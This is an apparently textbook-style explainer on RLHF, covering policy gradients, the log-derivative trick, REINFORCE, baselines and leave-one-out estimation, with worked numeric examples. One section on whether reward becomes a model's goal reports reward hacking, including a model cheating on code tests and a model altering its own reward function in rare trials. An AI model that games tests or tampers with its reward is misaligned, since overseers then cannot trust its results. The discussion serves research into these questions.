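# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: policy gradients and learned reward models

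## Language models as policies that earn rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of several responses is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from those judgements to score any response, and training then shifts the language model towards responses that score highly. The method became widely known through OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, but its parts are older. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for how well the action turned out, and changes to earn higher scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined human judgements, reinforcement learning and a large pretrained language model, training the model to continue book excerpts in a chosen style and to summarise articles.

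Treating a language model as a policy requires knowing what counts as an action and how probable each action is. Both follow from how the model produces text.

### Probabilities over text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever tokens it has produced so far, it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used had 50,257 tokens to choose from; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual range at 32,000 to 128,000. These raw numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

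$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This goes on until the draw produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The complete text $y$ that results is the response, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place:

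$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for all tokens before position $t$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, here $-0.693 - 0.916 - 0.105 = -1.714$.

*Course Prereqs*, Lambert's refresher for students of RLHF, gives two reasons for working with the sum. First, the product can be too small for a computer to store. If each token of a 2,000-token response had probability one half, the response would have a probability of about $10^{-602}$, which rounds to zero in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, but its logarithm would be about $-1386$, which is easily stored. Second, sums are easier to differentiate than products, and training consists largely of differentiating.

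### What imitation teaches

A language model has a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters and denoted $\theta$. Modern models have billions of them or more. During pretraining, the model processes a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and after each batch the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model picks up grammar, facts and styles of writing because these help it predict text, but this training does not teach it to be useful to people. For example, when a question on a web page is likely to be followed by more questions, a good predictor will continue with questions instead of an answer. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's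 instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning narrows the gap by teaching the model to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. People write good responses to a collection of prompts, and training continues as before on these pairs, except that only the response tokens count towards the objective.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) lists several limits of training a model to imitate human examples. The objective does not separate grave errors from trivial ones, so it may penalize an invented fact no more than a poorly chosen synonym. It also rewards the model for matching every human example, including the poor ones. Finally, the model always continues human text during training but continues its own text in use, and that text may drift away from anything the examples covered.

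"Learning to summarize from human feedback" compared models trained on human feedback with models trained only to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a feedback model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model about ten times larger. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback models wrote longer summaries. Among the models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation.

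### The classic pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues gave the procedure its standard form and used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate responses written by hired contractors, using about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts. The reward model supplied a reward for each response, and training raised the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model as it was before this stage. The contractors preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion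 parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, often with rewards from automatic checks of mathematics or code as well as from human preferences. But the reinforcement learning step has kept its basic form, and the mathematics below applies whatever the source of the reward.

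### Policy, reward and expected reward

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model already is one: for every prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. The notation $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ expresses this, with the subscript as a reminder that the probabilities depend on the parameters. The reward $R(x, y)$ is a single number that measures how good response $y$ is for prompt $x$. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the goal of training as making the following quantity as large as possible:

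$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y) \right] = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an expectation, an average weighted by probability. The sums on the right are this average written out, where $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing prompt $x$ from the training collection. If we repeatedly draw a prompt, let the model produce a response, and record the reward, the average reward converges to $J(\theta)$, the expected reward. The reward function is fixed in this formula, so training can raise $J$ only by moving probability from responses with low rewards to responses with high ones.

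Here is a small example that will return in later sections. Suppose the only prompt is a request to explain why the sky is blue, and only three responses are possible. Response A is correct but curt, B is wrong, and C is correct and clear. Their rewards, set by hand, are 1, 0 and 2 respectively. The policy has three parameters, one logit for each whole response, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities.

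| Response | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.609 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.099 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.693 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The last column adds up to an expected reward of 0.9. In ten typical draws, A would appear five times, B three times and C twice, for a total reward of 9. The best response, C, is currently the least likely. A policy that always produced C would have an expected reward of 2, the highest possible.

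A real model assigns logits to individual tokens rather than whole responses, and the number of possible responses is far larger. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write 24-token continuations in one of their tasks. With 50,257 tokens to choose from at each position, there are more than $10^{112}$ such continuations. That is too many to list in a table, so in practice $J$ has to be estimated from samples.

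### One action or many

The example treats a whole response as one action with one reward. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", which gives one payout per pull. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up in these terms. The model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends.

One can also describe the same process token by token. The state is the prompt together with all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task with many steps. It is unusually simple because only the choice of token is random. Every token receives a reward of zero except the end token, which receives $R(x, y)$ for the complete response. Han and Hu point out that the two descriptions have the same objective. The token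 rewards add up to $R(x, y)$, so the expected total is $J(\theta)$ in both.

The choice between treating each token or the whole response as an action still matters for algorithm design. With the token-level description, an algorithm can estimate how promising a half-finished response is and use that to credit or blame individual tokens. This usually requires an additional network to learn the estimates. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the addition isn't worthwhile, because only complete responses have real rewards and modeling partial ones adds complexity but no information. In its experiments with summaries and dialogue, treating the whole response as a single action simplified training and preserved performance. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning on language models starts from a network that already writes well and puts most of its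 probability on a few tokens at each step, so the instabilities that affect learners with a random start hardly arise. These results are good evidence for tasks with one prompt and one response, but they are less relevant to models that call tools or run code between stretches of text, where the intermediate steps have consequences of their own.

The token-level description also includes a discount factor $\gamma$. In most of reinforcement learning, $\gamma$ is a little below one, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps in the future is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. This keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end, and it expresses a preference for rewards that come soon. A response always ends, if need be at the length limit, so its total reward is finite without discounting, and the preference for early rewards can favour worse responses. Suppose the good response C has 100 tokens before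 its final one, the curt response A has 20, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. C's reward of 2 then shrinks to 0.73 and A's reward of 1 only to 0.82, so training would favour the worse answer because it is shorter. With negative rewards, discounting favours longer responses instead, because the penalty shrinks as the response gets longer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) accordingly treats the discount factor as a setting for how concise responses should be.

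For these reasons, nearly everyone sets $\gamma$ to 1, which turns discounting off. Ziegler and colleagues did so in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same in 2020. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the undiscounted setting standard for generating text. Lambert adds that the reward applies to the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to weight some of its tokens less than others. He expects that discounting may become relevant again for models that act over many separate steps, such as when browsing the web.

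### Gradients and gradient ascent

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the expected reward $J$. It contains one slope per parameter, the rate at which $J$ rises when that parameter increases slightly and the others stay fixed. In the example, increasing the logit of A by 0.01 and recomputing the softmax raises the expected reward from 0.9 by about 0.0005. The same change to the logit of B lowers it by 0.0027, and to the logit of C raises it by 0.0022. Dividing by 0.01 gives a gradient of roughly $(0.05, -0.27, 0.22)$. The slope for A is small because increasing its logit takes probability from both the bad response B and the good response C.

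Gradient ascent moves all parameters a short way along their slopes, computes the gradient afresh at the new position, and repeats:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta J$ is the gradient, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use the same procedure with the sign reversed, because they minimize an error. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares that version to finding low ground in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball may come to rest in a hollow that isn't the deepest one. Similarly, gradient ascent may stop on a hill that isn't the highest. It also needs short steps, because the gradient gives the slope only near the current parameters.

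Finding slopes by trial works for three parameters and three responses, but a language model would need billions of separate nudges, each followed by an average over more responses than anyone could list. The usual shortcut, using calculus to trace every parameter's effect through the network to the final number, doesn't work either. The reward depends on tokens drawn at random from the network's probabilities, and a token is either drawn or not, so the draw has no slope to trace. The log-derivative trick, an identity about the gradient of a probability, avoids both problems.

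## From expected reward to a gradient: the log-derivative trick

The parameters affect the expected reward $J(\theta)$ only through the probabilities of the responses. Response C in the example earns 2 whatever the logits are, so a program that draws C and differentiates its reward with respect to the logits gets zero, which is not the true gradient. Keane (2022) points out in *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* that automatic differentiation, the software technique that computes gradients for neural networks, fails in many such problems because it omits the terms that come from changing probabilities.

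The log-derivative trick keeps these terms. It rewrites the gradient as an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it from samples. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) count the trick among the field's foundational tools in their survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

### The derivation

Take a single prompt $x$. The probabilities of the prompts do not depend on $\theta$, so a result for one prompt carries over to the average over all of them. The expected reward is a sum over responses:

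$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and $R(x, y)$ is a constant factor in each term:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is correct, but sampling cannot estimate it directly. In an average over the model's own responses, each term contains the probability of its response as a factor. Here the gradient of the probability stands in that place. The trick brings the probability back. The derivative of $\log u$ is $1/u$, so by the chain rule

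$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

and multiplying both sides by the probability gives

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

For instance, raising the logit of response A raises its log-probability at a rate of 0.5. A has probability 0.5, so the probability itself rises at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Substituting the identity into the sum gives

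$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The sum is now an expectation over responses drawn from the policy, so we can estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results.

The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is called the score vector of the response, a name that comes from statistics and is unrelated to rewards. A small change of the parameters in its direction makes the response more likely. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score vector is also a sum over tokens. Backpropagation, the standard way of tracing slopes backwards through a network, computes it. According to a bound Keane cites,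 this kind of calculation takes at most about four times as long as evaluating the function itself, however many parameters there are.

### Moving the gradient inside the sum

The second line of the derivation is easy to justify for text. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so the sum has finitely many terms, and softmax probabilities change smoothly with the logits. The reward must not depend on $\theta$, because otherwise the product rule would add a second term, the average of $\nabla_\theta R$.

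When outcomes are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's joint, the sum becomes an integral, and moving the gradient inside it takes more care. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives three conditions that together are sufficient. The probability density must be continuously differentiable in the parameters. The density times the reward must be integrable and differentiable at every parameter setting. A single integrable function must bound the magnitude of the product of the reward and the density's gradient at all parameter settings.

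The log-derivative trick also requires that the set of possible outcomes not change with the parameters. Suppose $y$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and $\theta$, and the reward is $y$ itself. The expected reward is $\theta/2$, so its derivative is $1/2$. The density is $1/\theta$, the derivative of its logarithm is $-1/\theta$, and the formula gives $-\tfrac{\theta}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\theta} = -1/2$, which has the wrong sign. The formula includes the effect of the density falling as the interval grows, but leaves out the new outcomes at the upper end. Softmax avoids the problem because it gives every token some probability at every parameter setting.

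### The example worked exactly

With one logit per response, the log-probability of response $y$ is $z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The score vector's entry for logit $z_k$ is the derivative of this log-probability with respect to $z_k$, which is $1 - \pi(k)$ if $k$ is the sampled response $y$ and $-\pi(k)$ otherwise.

| Response drawn | Probability | Reward | Score vector (A, B, C) | Product of all three |
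|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0.25, −0.15, −0.10) |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) | (−0.20, −0.12, 0.32) |

The last column adds up to $(0.05, -0.27, 0.22)$, the same gradient that nudging the logits gave. Doing the sum with symbols instead of numbers produces a formula for each logit:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = \pi(k)\,\bigl(R(k) - J\bigr)$$

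For A this is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.05$, for B it is $0.3 \times (0 - 0.9) = -0.27$, and for C it is $0.2 \times (2 - 0.9) = 0.22$. The comparison with the average reward arises from the derivation itself, because the probabilities must add up to one and a response can gain probability only if others lose it.

A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 moves the probabilities to about 0.52, 0.23 and 0.25, and the expected reward rises from 0.9 to 1.02. The step raised A's logit because A's reward of 1 was slightly above the average. That reward is now slightly below the average, so the next step will lower A's logit.

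The factor $\pi(k)$ makes learning slow for responses the policy rarely samples. If C had a probability of 0.001, and A and B kept their ratio of five to three, the slope for C's logit would be about 0.0014 instead of 0.22, even though C would still be the best response by a wide margin.

### REINFORCE and its forerunners

In reinforcement learning the formula goes back to Williams (1992), who derived it for neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. After each trial, Williams's rule changes every weight $w$ of the network by

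$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)\,e$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, a number that serves to reduce noise. The last factor, $e$, is the weight's "characteristic eligibility", which is its entry in the score vector. Williams named the family of rules REINFORCE, an acronym that spells out the factors in this product. Lambert suspects that the word came first and the expansion second.

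Williams proved that the average change never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it equals $\alpha$ times the gradient when all weights share one learning rate. For a unit that outputs 0 or 1 through a logistic function, the eligibility of a weight is $(y - p)x$, where $p$ is the probability of a 1 and $x$ is the input on that weight. The factor $y - p$ is the two-response version of the rule in the example. These results concern the direction of the average change, and Williams had no general proof that the method converges. In simulations, it sometimes settled on a policy that was only locally optimal.

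*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* traces the idea to several groups in the 1960s, including Miller and Rubinstein. Miller used it in 1967 to design stable nuclear reactors, and Rubinstein used it in 1969 in early work on optimisation by random sampling. In the 1980s Glynn, and separately Reiman and Weiss, developed it again to study queues, calling it the likelihood ratio method.

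### Many steps and an unknown environment

A model that searches the web or runs code does not produce its whole text alone. It writes a query, receives a page and continues from there. The record of such an episode is a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and its probability includes factors that belong to the environment:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

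The probability $P$ that a search engine returns a particular page is unknown and would be hopeless to model. Fortunately, the gradient does not require it. The derivation goes through as before with $\tau$ in place of $y$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting state and the environment's responses contribute terms without $\theta$, whose gradients are zero. Only the policy's own terms remain:

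$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

The parameters influence which pages come back because they influence the queries, and the terms for the queries already include this effect. In practice, the training code computes log-probabilities for the tokens the model wrote and masks out the rest.

Some tasks give rewards $r_t$ along the way, and $R(\tau)$ is then their total. The formula above multiplies every action by this total, including rewards that arrived before the action. These earlier rewards contribute nothing on average, because the average score vector is zero:

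$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Once the model has reached state $s_t$, all earlier rewards are fixed numbers. Multiplying them by the score vector of the next action and averaging over the possible actions gives zero. So each action needs only the rewards that follow it:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \Bigl( \sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'} \Bigr) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

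Suppose a coding model earns 1 for finding the faulty file and later 2 for repairing it. The actions that led to the file have weight 3, and later actions have weight 2. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of its course Spinning Up, explains that the gradient terms pairing an action with earlier rewards average to zero but vary from sample to sample. Dropping them therefore reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. When the only reward comes at the end, as in the classic RLHF pipeline, it follows every token, so the two formulas are the same.

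### The policy gradient theorem

Writers often use "policy gradient theorem" for any of these formulas, but the name belongs to a different result. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999) proved it in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. For an episode without discounting, it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a Q^\pi(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

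Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Changing the policy changes both quantities, but the formula contains neither derivative. To prove the formula, we write the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it, differentiate, and repeat the substitution along the whole trajectory.

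REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the reward that followed. The policy gradient theorem replaces this single sample with its expectation, $Q^\pi$, which a second network can learn to estimate. Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient can stay exact with such an estimate, provided that the estimate has converged and its form matches the policy's in a particular way. Replacing $Q^\pi$ with the observed reward recovers REINFORCE, and they remark that Williams's theory can be read as implying their theorem. When a whole response is treated as one action, $Q^\pi$ is $R(x, y)$. The difference between the observed reward and its expectation matters when an algorithm assigns credit to individual tokens.

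### A reward that nobody differentiates

The derivation never differentiates $R$, so the reward does not have to be differentiable. RLHF depends on this. Training needs only the value of the reward for each sampled response, not how that value was produced. It could come from a rule that counts words, a program that runs tests, a person who types in a number, or another network, such as a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

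The method can increase expected reward without knowing the slope of the reward because it compares responses. Since the average score vector is zero, the gradient equals the covariance between the reward and the score vector. The gradient for a parameter is positive when the responses that become more likely as the parameter increases tend to have higher rewards. The drawback is that the whole response gets a single number. If an answer contains nine sound sentences and one false one, you can't tell from the reward which one is false. Williams remarked that REINFORCE spreads credit or blame uniformly over the past, and found it especially slow on tasks with many steps.

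The pathwise gradient, also known as the reparameterisation gradient, uses the derivative of the reward, whereas the log-derivative formula uses only its value. Williams described the idea as backpropagating through a random number generator. Suppose the outcome is a number $y = \mu + z$, where $\mu$ is the parameter and $z$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. If the reward is $-(y-3)^2$ and $\mu$ is 1, the true slope of the expected reward is 4. The pathwise method holds the noise fixed and differentiates the reward through $y$, which gives $-2(y-3)$. For a draw of $y = 2$, this estimate is 2, which has the right sign. The log-derivative formula multiplies the reward of $-1$ by a score of $y - \mu = 1$ and gets $-1$, which has the wrong sign. Both estimates average to 4 over many draws. In the comparisons in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, the pathwise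 gradient was often less noisy, though no ranking held for every reward function.

In its plain form, this method does not work for text, because sampling a token has no useful gradient even with the noise held fixed. A reward model is a differentiable network, but its gradients cannot pass back through the choice of a token. Policy gradient methods therefore treat even a reward model as a black box.

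### The same gradient as supervised learning, with weights

Supervised fine-tuning also follows score vectors, because its gradient is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses that somebody else wrote. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a teacher's responses as reinforcement learning in which the teacher writes the responses and each one has a weight of 1. If the model trained on its own samples with a weight of 1 for each, the average gradient would be zero and it would learn nothing. A model that trains on its own samples therefore learns only from their rewards.

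One can also rewrite the supervised gradient as an average over the model's own responses. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration and 0 for anything else, with an additional weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the demonstration is C, the model draws it a fifth of the time and each draw counts five times. Wu and colleagues argue that this weight becomes too large when the model finds the demonstration improbable, and that this helps explain why supervised fine-tuning generalises less well than reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) objects that the probability of drawing the demonstration cancels the weight on average, so the gradient on the logits stays bounded. In the example, no entry of that gradient can exceed 1 in size, however improbable C becomes. The objection is sound, so rewriting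 the gradient this way cannot by itself explain a difference in generalisation. It also doesn't change the training data, in which each token still follows demonstrated text rather than text the model wrote.

Because of this resemblance, programmers can reuse the tools of supervised learning by defining a "loss" equal to minus the average of reward times log-probability. At the current parameters, with fresh samples, gradient descent on this loss is the same as gradient ascent on expected reward. But OpenAI warns that the loss does not measure performance. In the example, the loss rises from 0.99 to an average of 1.03 on new samples from the new policy after the gradient step above, even though the expected reward improves from 0.9 to 1.02.

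### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Turner (2022), in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the common description of reinforcement learning as producing systems that want reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. Turner argues that training does not produce such systems by default, because reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations whether or not the system cares about reward or even represents it. A 2023 note limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not learn a model of their environment, such as REINFORCE and its later relative PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

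In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's decisions depend on what it detects about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendency to act on what it detects about them. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, but the robot's training so far hasn't made it act for the sake of the button.

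Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for whatever always accompanies reward in training. If the robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

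Turner originally argued that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but withdrew this claim in November 2022 as untrue in general. The formula supports the correction. A score vector has an entry for every parameter, and the update changes the parameters whose adjustment would make the response more likely. These are not necessarily the ones that did most to produce it.

The essay remains controversial. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024) reports the essayist Gwern's opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of the dispute is about whether "target" refers to the training procedure, which one commenter on the essay said does search for a policy with high reward, or to the finished policy, which may pursue something else. Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that reward-seeking does not follow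 by definition but considers various forms of it very likely, and cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on automatic tests of its code.

Turner (2025) replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that cheating on a test differs from caring about the reward number. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic nudged Claude towards altering its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Tampering was rare in that set-up, but the result reveals little about motives, and Turner concedes that nobody can reliably test why a model acted as it did. Turner also concedes that language models, unlike the robot, have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning aimed at reward can occur early and training can then strengthen it. Several readers doubted that the distinction matters much in practice,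 because a model determined to pass its tests by any means is dangerous whether or not it cares about reward.

The formula shows that it is wrong to say reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. The reward is a number that multiplies the score vector after the response is complete. The network does not have to receive it as an input, and no term refers to what the network represents or aims at. But the formula does not rule out reward-seekers. If reasoning about how to earn reward leads to better-rewarded responses, training makes those responses more likely, along with any of that reasoning the model writes out as part of them.

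Training may also not favor either kind of policy over the other. Suppose one policy nearly always gives response C because C is clear, and another does so because C has a reward of 2. Their expected rewards are the same, and the gradient is close to zero for both. They would behave differently only on prompts where the clearest response does not have the highest reward. If training contains no such prompts, only experiments can show which policy it has produced.

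## Estimating the gradient from samples

The log-derivative trick turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own responses, which training estimates from a sample of $n$ responses:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x, y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which means it estimates an average by random sampling. It is unbiased, so if we repeated the procedure many times, the estimates would average out to the true gradient. This is true even when $n$ is 1, because the expectation of each term is the true gradient. It requires the responses to come from exactly the policy whose gradient the program computes, which real systems achieve only approximately.

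An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true gradient. In the example with three responses, the true gradient is $(0.05, -0.27, 0.22)$. A single draw of C gives $2 \times (-0.5, -0.3, 0.8) = (-1, -0.6, 1.6)$. A draw of A, which happens half the time, gives $(0.5, -0.3, -0.2)$, and a step in that direction makes the best response, C, less likely. A draw of B gives zero because B's reward is zero.

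The total variance measures this scatter as the average squared distance between a single-draw estimate and the true gradient. In the example it is about 0.85. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error, the typical distance from the true gradient, shrinks with the square root of $n$. The standard error for one draw is 0.92, while the true gradient has a length of only 0.35. Reducing the error to a tenth of that length takes nearly 700 draws. When each draw is a response of several thousand tokens, this requires a lot of compute, and there are other ways to reduce the noise that require less.

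### Subtracting a baseline

The cheapest one relies on the identity from the previous section that the average score vector is zero. In the example, half of A's score vector, three tenths of B's and a fifth of C's add up to $(0, 0, 0)$. We can therefore subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from every reward without changing the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R(x, y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta J(\theta) - b \cdot 0 = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

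According to Han and Hu, the baseline may depend on the prompt and may itself be random, but given the prompt it must be independent of the sampled response. If each response's own reward were its baseline, for example, the reward minus the baseline would always be zero and the policy would never learn.

The difference $R - b$ is the simplest form of the advantage. A natural choice for $b$ is the expected reward, 0.9 in the example.

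| Response drawn | Probability | Estimate without baseline | Advantage | Estimate with baseline 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | 0.1 | (0.05, −0.03, −0.02) |
| B | 0.3 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.9 | (0.45, −0.63, 0.18) |
| C | 0.2 | (−1, −0.6, 1.6) | 1.1 | (−0.55, −0.33, 0.88) |

Both columns of estimates average to the true gradient, but the baseline cuts the total variance from 0.85 to 0.30, so the same accuracy takes about a third as many draws. The variance for B's logit rises from 0.044 to 0.068, because a draw of B used to contribute zero and now contributes −0.63, but the variances for A and C fall by much more. The total variance is a quadratic function of $b$ with its minimum at 0.94, slightly above the expected reward of 0.9, though moving there lowers the variance by less than half a percent.

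Without a baseline, the noise in the gradient estimate depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If we add 10 to every reward in the example, A, B and C earn 11, 10 and 12. The true gradient stays the same, by the identity above, but the total variance grows from 0.85 to about 74.5. Even sampling the wrong answer B now produces a large update towards B. A baseline of 10.9 brings the variance back to 0.30. This matters for RLHF because a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero.

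The exact expected reward of a language model is unknown, so training has to estimate it. One baseline that takes little compute is the running average of all rewards so far. However, it ignores the prompt, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can have a positive advantage, while an excellent answer to a hard prompt can have a negative one. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) compares several alternatives. One of them, ReMax, uses the reward of the response produced by always picking the most probable token. In the example, that response would be A, with a reward of 1, and the total variance would be 0.31. ReMax needs one additional response per prompt.

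### The loss in code

With advantages in place of rewards, the loss from the previous section takes one line of code:

```
loss = -(log_probs * advantages).mean()
```

Here `log_probs` holds the log-probability of each sampled response, and the program treats the advantages as fixed numbers. The loss rose in the earlier example although the expected reward improved, and it can fall while the policy gets worse. An ordinary loss measures error on a fixed set of data, but this batch came from the policy itself. OpenAI explains in its course that the loss is no longer connected to performance after the first step, because the changed policy would no longer produce the same batch.

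Suppose a batch contains a single draw of A, and the baseline is 1.5. The advantage is −0.5 and the loss is $0.5 \log \pi(A)$, which falls without limit as A's probability approaches zero. If the program keeps minimizing the loss on this batch, A's probability moves to B and C. B gains faster because it started out more likely, and it eventually takes nearly all the probability. By then the expected reward has dropped from 0.9 to almost 0, even though the loss is still falling. The average reward of fresh responses is therefore the quantity to watch during training.

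### Comparing responses to the same prompt

If the program draws several responses to each prompt, they can supply each other's baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) draws a group of $G$ responses and gives each one the average reward of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R(x, y_j)$$

The other responses are independent of $y_i$, so the estimate stays unbiased. With four draws in the example, the total variance is 0.21 without a baseline and 0.11 with the leave-one-out baseline. Using the exact expected reward as the baseline would give 0.08. The leave-one-out variance is higher because an average of three rewards is noisy.

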